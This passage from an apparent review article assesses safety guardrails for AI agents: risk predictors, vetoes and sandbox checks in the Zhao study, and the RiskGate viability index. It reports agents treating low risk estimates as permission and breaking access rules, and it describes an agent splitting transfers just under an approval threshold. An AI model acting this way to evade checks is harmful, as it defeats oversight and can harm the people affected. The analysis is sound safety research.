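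The predictor's advice did little to improve safety in either environment. In the office tasks, the agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next proposal, but at most a fifth of the recorded cases went from unsafe to safe. Some agents treated a low risk estimate as permission. One asked about a compliance report it had drafted, received a risk estimate of zero and filed the report unchanged. The benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

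The veto also raised the average number of tokens per office task from about 135,000 to 850,000, a factor of 6.3, and tripled the number per household task.

### How reliable were the predictions?

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictors separately on recorded runs that stopped at some action. The task was to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The later action was up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and up to three in the household tasks.

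Many predictors had good overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions, which is possible because most actions are harmless. Several also became much worse at detecting risks and naming the rule at stake after the first action. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept detecting a fairly stable share of risks when it judged the later action directly.

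This test is harder than viability prediction in one respect, because whether the fourth action will break a rule depends on what the agent does before then. Viability depends only on whether some safe course of action remains.

### Does foresight cause the gain?

Zhao and colleagues then damaged the predictions while leaving the veto switched on. They also tried replacing them with the result of a sandbox test, in which the proposed action runs in a separate copy of the environment. These are the office scores for Qwen:

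| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions, no veto | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced by unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgment reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when predictions are corrupted, so a gain doesn't prove that the agent used the forecast. This is convincing as a claim about the agent's reading of the forecast. But four of their five kinds of damage affect only the explanation, the risk score or the suggested action, and leave intact the yes-or-no risk judgment that drives the veto. With unrelated text, the guardrail therefore still blocked actions based on a real prediction, but the agent didn't learn why, which may be why it completed less. The pattern also varied by model, as unrelated text raised GLM's safety score too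 but lowered Gemini's.

Only the reversal corrupts the veto, because the guardrail then blocks actions it rates as safe and passes those it rates as dangerous. Qwen's safety score still rose, but the agent accomplished almost nothing. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but only 4.7 for completion. An agent that is prevented from working breaks few rules, so the safety score alone can't show whether a veto is well informed. The normal veto produced most of the same safety with six times the completion, so it did matter whether the veto blocked the dangerous actions or the safe ones.

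The study lacks two controls that would separate foresight from other explanations. One is a veto that blocks the same share of actions at random, which would measure how much safety comes from blocking actions in itself. The other is a veto that checks only whether the present action breaks a rule, since the guardrail's gains may come from detecting current violations rather than predicting later ones.

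The sandbox comes close to the second control, because it reveals the actual result of the next action. It did about as well as normal predictions for Qwen and GLM, and it raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4. Violations remained in every case. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to later decisions that went against what the sandbox revealed. Gaps in the checks are another possible cause, because no rule-breaking action could have gone through if the sandbox had tested every action against every rule and the guardrail had blocked each one that failed.

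The study is thus strong evidence against giving an agent predictions as advice to make it safer. It is weaker evidence against an automatic veto, which helped in the office tasks and had mixed effects in the household ones. It doesn't test a filter like ReGuard, which learns its safety value from the outcomes of many simulated runs and learns its backup alongside that value.

### Governing an agent by a viability kernel

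Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, apply viability theory to an agent's behaviour over hundreds of decisions. Their system, RiskGate, tracks how far an agent is from three limits: one on changes in its pattern of actions, one on unequal treatment of different groups, and one on the stability of RiskGate's own adjustments. Each distance is at most 1 and reaches zero at the limit. A "viability index" combines them:

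VI = 0.5 × drift distance + 0.3 × fairness distance + 0.2 × stability distance.

RiskGate fits a straight line to recent values of the index and estimates when the index will reach zero. It can then tighten its thresholds or stop the agent, but it can't loosen a threshold without a human.

Marín and Chaudhary prove that RiskGate always has a permitted way to stay viable. The proof is short because they count a stopped agent as viable, and RiskGate can always stop it. They call the theorem deliberately weak. They leave open whether the agent could keep working within the limits, which would depend on how fast its behaviour drifts and how well tightening counteracts the drift.

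The index can also warn far too late. In a worked example, an agent that assesses loan applications gradually begins to reject one group more often. After 300 decisions, the three distances are 0.960, 0.376 and 0.833, so the index is 0.76. The two larger distances keep it high despite the low one. At its current rate of decline, the index would reach zero after about 1,200 more decisions, but the fairness limit is only 181 decisions away. Marín and Chaudhary describe the estimate as conservative, but it overstates the remaining time, which makes it less safe. In the example, a separate limit on the difference between groups triggers the intervention.

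In a second example, an agent attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below a $5,000 approval threshold. The index hardly changes, but a hand-written rule about sequences of transfers blocks the fifth.

The numbers in both examples are assumptions. Marín and Chaudhary report no detection rates, false alarm rates or comparisons with other systems, and leave an empirical evaluation to later work.
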